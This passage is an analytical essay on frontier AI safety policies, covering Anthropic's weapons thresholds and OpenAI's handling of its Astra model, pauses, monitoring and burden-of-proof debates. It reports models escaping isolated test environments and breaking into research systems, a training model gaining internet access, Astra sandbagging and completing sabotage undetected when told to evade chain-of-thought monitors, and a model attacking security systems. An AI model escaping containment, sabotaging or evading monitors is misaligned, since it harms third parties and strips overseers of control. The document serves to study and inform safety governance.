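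Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mostly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending the release would cause the same reaction. They viewed the policy more favourably after comparing the alternatives. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even if it had kept the commitment. It could instead have used an escape clause, which since 2024 had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Using the clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small. Williams and Freund preferred an open admission that it would not pause alone.

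Critics reply that Anthropic had let people believe its earlier promises were binding. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it, and some people now trust its new promises less. Other developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may weaken them without adding comparable reports. Williams and Freund add that if the obstacle is that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind all developers.

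The argument about incentives is a convincing case against letting a company judge whether it has crossed its own expensive threshold. It is a weaker case for removing the expense, because someone else could make the judgement and the limit could stay. Version 3.4 describes governance by third parties as probably the best way to apply its recommendations, but it requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves important information out of its public version. Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must approve some decisions, and the trust can request a review. Otherwise the company still writes the tests, interprets the results and publishes the verdict. It also still has reasons to report low risk, since admitting danger could attract regulators and put off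 customers.

The events of May 2025 are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Anthropic acted on an unresolved doubt when the safeguards were nearly ready and only moderately burdensome. The events don't show how it would have acted on the same doubt if the old policy had required a long pause.

### Below the next threshold, with less certainty

Anthropic's policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

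Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged it to be below CB-2. In the model's system card, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two statements are consistent, because a model can greatly help a team without replacing its scarcest expert. But a reader told only that the model is below the threshold would be too reassured. Anthropic had revised the wording of this threshold on May 26, two weeks before the launch, saying that the new version better matched the danger it had in mind. That may well be true, but a company that both defines the threshold and tests for it can place a model below it either through the test results or by changing the definition.

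The safeguards were stricter than the verdict. Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 taking over some requests. This affected under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The share was far higher for biologists because the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It cut those blocks by about 85% in August, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but kept them for risky fields such as virology and toxicology.

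SafeOpt also starts with a small permitted region and enlarges it, but Anthropic has different evidence to work with. It can quickly learn that its classifiers are too strict by counting the harmless questions they block, but if they are too loose, it may not find out until someone succeeds in misusing the model.

Anthropic reached the same two judgments about later models. In July it put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged the model's biological and chemical risk to be no greater than that of Mythos 5, so it applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also places that model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. In September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The public version of Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, again has extra safeguards,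 and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for access to Mythos.

Outside reviewers have questioned how long such verdicts can last. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test its reviewers knew of for the threshold dated from May, three months and several models earlier. Human studies are more realistic, but models improve faster than the studies can be repeated.

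In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold, but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. A margin works only if it is larger than the next improvement. If the successor to the model that scored 60 gains 45 points instead of the 15 allowed for, it scores 105, and the company finds out only after training it. Anthropic would then need stronger safeguards at short notice, and the current policy would not generally require it to wait for them.

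## OpenAI's Astra models: limits on training and staff use as well as release

Anthropic chose Opus 4's safeguards when it released the model. A limit that applies only at release is enough only if the model can't do much harm before then. That isn't true of a model that can run programs and break into computers, because its developer has to let it do both in training and testing.

In July 2026, models got out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had no plans to release, so a release review would never have examined it.

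Research can also be riskier than ordinary use. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one. Researchers may use it on an unusual scale, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its rules for dangerous capabilities in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability thresholds in each of three fields.

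| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or attacks such targets in new ways given only a general goal |
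| Improving AI | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs tight security while OpenAI develops it. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large numbers of staff use it. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

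Parts of the framework resemble the asymmetric rule. The framework sets thresholds only for severe harms that people would feel immediately or could not remedy, which rule out learning by trial and error. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in a safety test, testers must either work around this or pessimistically assume a conservative upper bound on its ability.

The instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing a weak standard. But it would have been hard to write a good standard in 2025 for an ability that no model had yet shown.

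### From possibly High to possibly Critical

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 had scored 27% in August on an exercise in which players break into practice systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was now assuming new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI could be this pessimistic before testing the models because it can still sell a High model with safeguards. In February 2026 the company released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

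On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Opus 4, but Astra was still in development. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also told the US government it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time that a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

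OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The monitoring rules contain a small version of the asymmetric rule, in that an alarm counts as real unless staff can show it is false. The system alerts staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

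### How OpenAI classified Astra

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The evidence came from automated tests and experts.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The score is weaker evidence of Astra's ability than it seems, because some of the flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown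 flaws.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The threshold concerns "many" critical systems, so the classification still involved some extrapolation, but these attacks are much more direct evidence of danger than the written plans in Anthropic's trial.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. As with Opus 4, the company acted on the worrying conclusion when the safeguards were ready, so the label no longer prevented a release.

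The evidence for the safeguards is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

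Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and reveals less evidence of misbehaviour in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer alarms are encouraging only to the extent that the monitors would still notice such behaviour. OpenAI points out that Astra evaded monitors mostly when instructed to and respected security restrictions more often overall.

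### What ended each pause

A company can get stuck in a pause if it has no safe way to collect the evidence it needs to resume. It can also end a pause too easily, by changing the requirement to fit the evidence it already has.

In August, OpenAI held back its largest run but avoided paralysis by using smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. SafeOpt expands its safe set in a similar way, but its proof depends on a known limit to how quickly safety can change. No one knows such a limit for AI training, and a large run may produce abilities that the smaller ones showed no sign of.

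OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Ten days earlier, it had said it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. It published some of that evidence on September 1, but it hadn't said in its August posts what result would be good enough. Outsiders can see that OpenAI improved its safeguards, but they can't tell whether any plausible result would have kept the run on hold.

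OpenAI was also revising its rules at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. The known changes make the rules stricter, which counts against calling them a loophole. But within 25 days of its first warning about Astra, OpenAI had chosen the new safeguards, tested them and found them sufficient for release, so it could have made the rules stricter while already expecting to meet them.

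Another pause began on September 20. A model in training found a gap in its isolation and gained limited internet access. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert had the highest priority, this response was far slower than the company's August rule called for. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

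This pause had a clearer end. OpenAI looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. But the work that justified restarting the largest run only 23 days earlier had not closed the gap, so the August evidence was less complete than OpenAI had thought. The monitors, which OpenAI had also strengthened in August, did work.

OpenAI has not published the total cost of the pauses. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the August changes, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for systems that met the new standard. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company does not intend to pass the cost of monitoring on to customers directly. The length of the release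 delay is unknown because OpenAI had never announced a release date.

### A review before each stage

On November 18 OpenAI set out its new system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next of three stages, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short. 日本時事新聞 summarises what protects people at each stage:

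| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

In research, OpenAI doesn't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. It has to assume that a model might try to escape, and limit the harm if it does. Suppose isolation fails to stop 1% of escape attempts and monitoring misses 10% of attempts. If these failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed in 0.1% of attempts. If monitoring misses every attempt that gets past isolation, the figure is 1%, the same as with no monitoring. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when their members share an error. OpenAI tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest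 models try to break out, which is a good test for present models but may not be for their successors.

A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For OpenAI's most advanced models, output also stops if the control system goes down. The 35-second limit wouldn't have mattered much in September, when most of the delay had causes other than the speed of a switch. More importantly, the work now stops automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If detection were as slow as in September, this would cut the model's time online from more than two and a half hours to about 16 minutes.

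The risk changes greatly when staff start using a model, because it is no longer isolated and can access the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Astra had already gone through a version of this process, with tests that could block internal use and a period of restricted access before wider use by staff.

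The written argument for passing such a gate is called a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company. That claim could rest on narrower ones, such as that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempted break-outs and timed drills. If monitoring later becomes less reliable, a reader can see which claim fails.

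*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A case for training a model in isolation therefore gives little support for letting the same model read staff messages, which is a reason to hold a new review at each stage.

OpenAI doesn't yet have full safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the second pause, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called complete safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI's own staff would also write and judge the cases. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin independent checks of its models, safeguards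 and monitoring, too late for the decision to release Astra.

### Who has to prove what

By August 7 nobody had shown whether Astra was Critical, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof.

European rules put it mainly on the developer. Independent experts drafted the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable with a *safety margin*. The margin has to cover errors in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people might get around. The formula $a + e + g < T$ from the discussion of rule-out evaluations includes allowances for the first two. The Code gives no number for the margin and lets each company propose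 its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company can still set itself a lenient test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements, including the EU's, and leaves the Preparedness Framework in force where OpenAI's own practice goes further.

A draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under such a law, the doubt of August 7 would probably not have been enough to stop Astra. Even the finding of September 1 might not have been enough, since OpenAI could have pointed to its safeguards and argued that no catastrophe was imminent.

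The size of the possible mistakes gives one way to choose between the two. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $H$ the harm from allowing a dangerous one and $B$ the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected loss if

$$pH > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If $H$ is 99 times $B$, the government should block the model whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. Requiring the government to show that danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. This calculation favours putting the burden of proof on the developer for catastrophic risks, provided that delay is much less harmful.

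Knowledge and incentives both favor putting the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them, so it can produce evidence far more easily than a government can. It also has more reason to investigate if it can't release a model until doubts about safety are resolved. Requiring that the danger be imminent also works poorly for training. The July incident happened during training, before outsiders had any evidence to take to court.

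One reason to put the burden on the government is to limit the abuse of power. Officials who can block a model until its developer proves it safe may use that power to punish a company they dislike or protect a rival, and a court that demands evidence is a safeguard against this. Another reason is that a developer can't prove a model will never escape, however many break-out attempts fail, so a strict enough official could keep any model off the market forever. The EU's margin avoids that extreme by requiring acceptable risk instead of proof of safety, but someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

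### Can caution forbid every option?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more broadly to putting the burden on whoever wants to act. He was criticising strong versions of the *precautionary principle*, which call for regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative. But regulation and inaction can cause serious harm too. Keeping a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects patients from side effects, but some may die waiting. Sunstein argued that the principle, applied consistently, forbids both approving the drug and withholding it, and that it seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

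Astra could cause harm whether OpenAI releases it or withholds it. Attackers might use the model to find flaws in critical systems, but defenders need the same ability so they can repair those flaws first, as OpenAI argued in August. A pause could also let less careful developers take the lead, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Suppose the limit on harm is 5, the worst case from a full release is 10 and the worst case from withholding the model is 8. Someone who is pessimistic about both options has no permissible choice, because both worst cases exceed the limit.

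The asymmetric rule avoids this problem only when it has a safe baseline, such as a setting that keeps a drone in the air. For an AI company, the obvious baseline is to wait, which is safe only if nobody else soon releases something equally dangerous with weaker safeguards. That was a reasonable assumption during OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, but it would be much less reasonable over a year.

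Sunstein did support precautions against catastrophes, as long as the people choosing them also count the risks those precautions create. A limited release is often the best way to guard against a catastrophe while taking those risks into account. If giving Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities only to vetted defenders lowers the worst case to 4, that option meets the limit even when full release and complete withholding do not.

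An agreement between developers would make waiting safer too. OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and on November 30 it proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. But as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.
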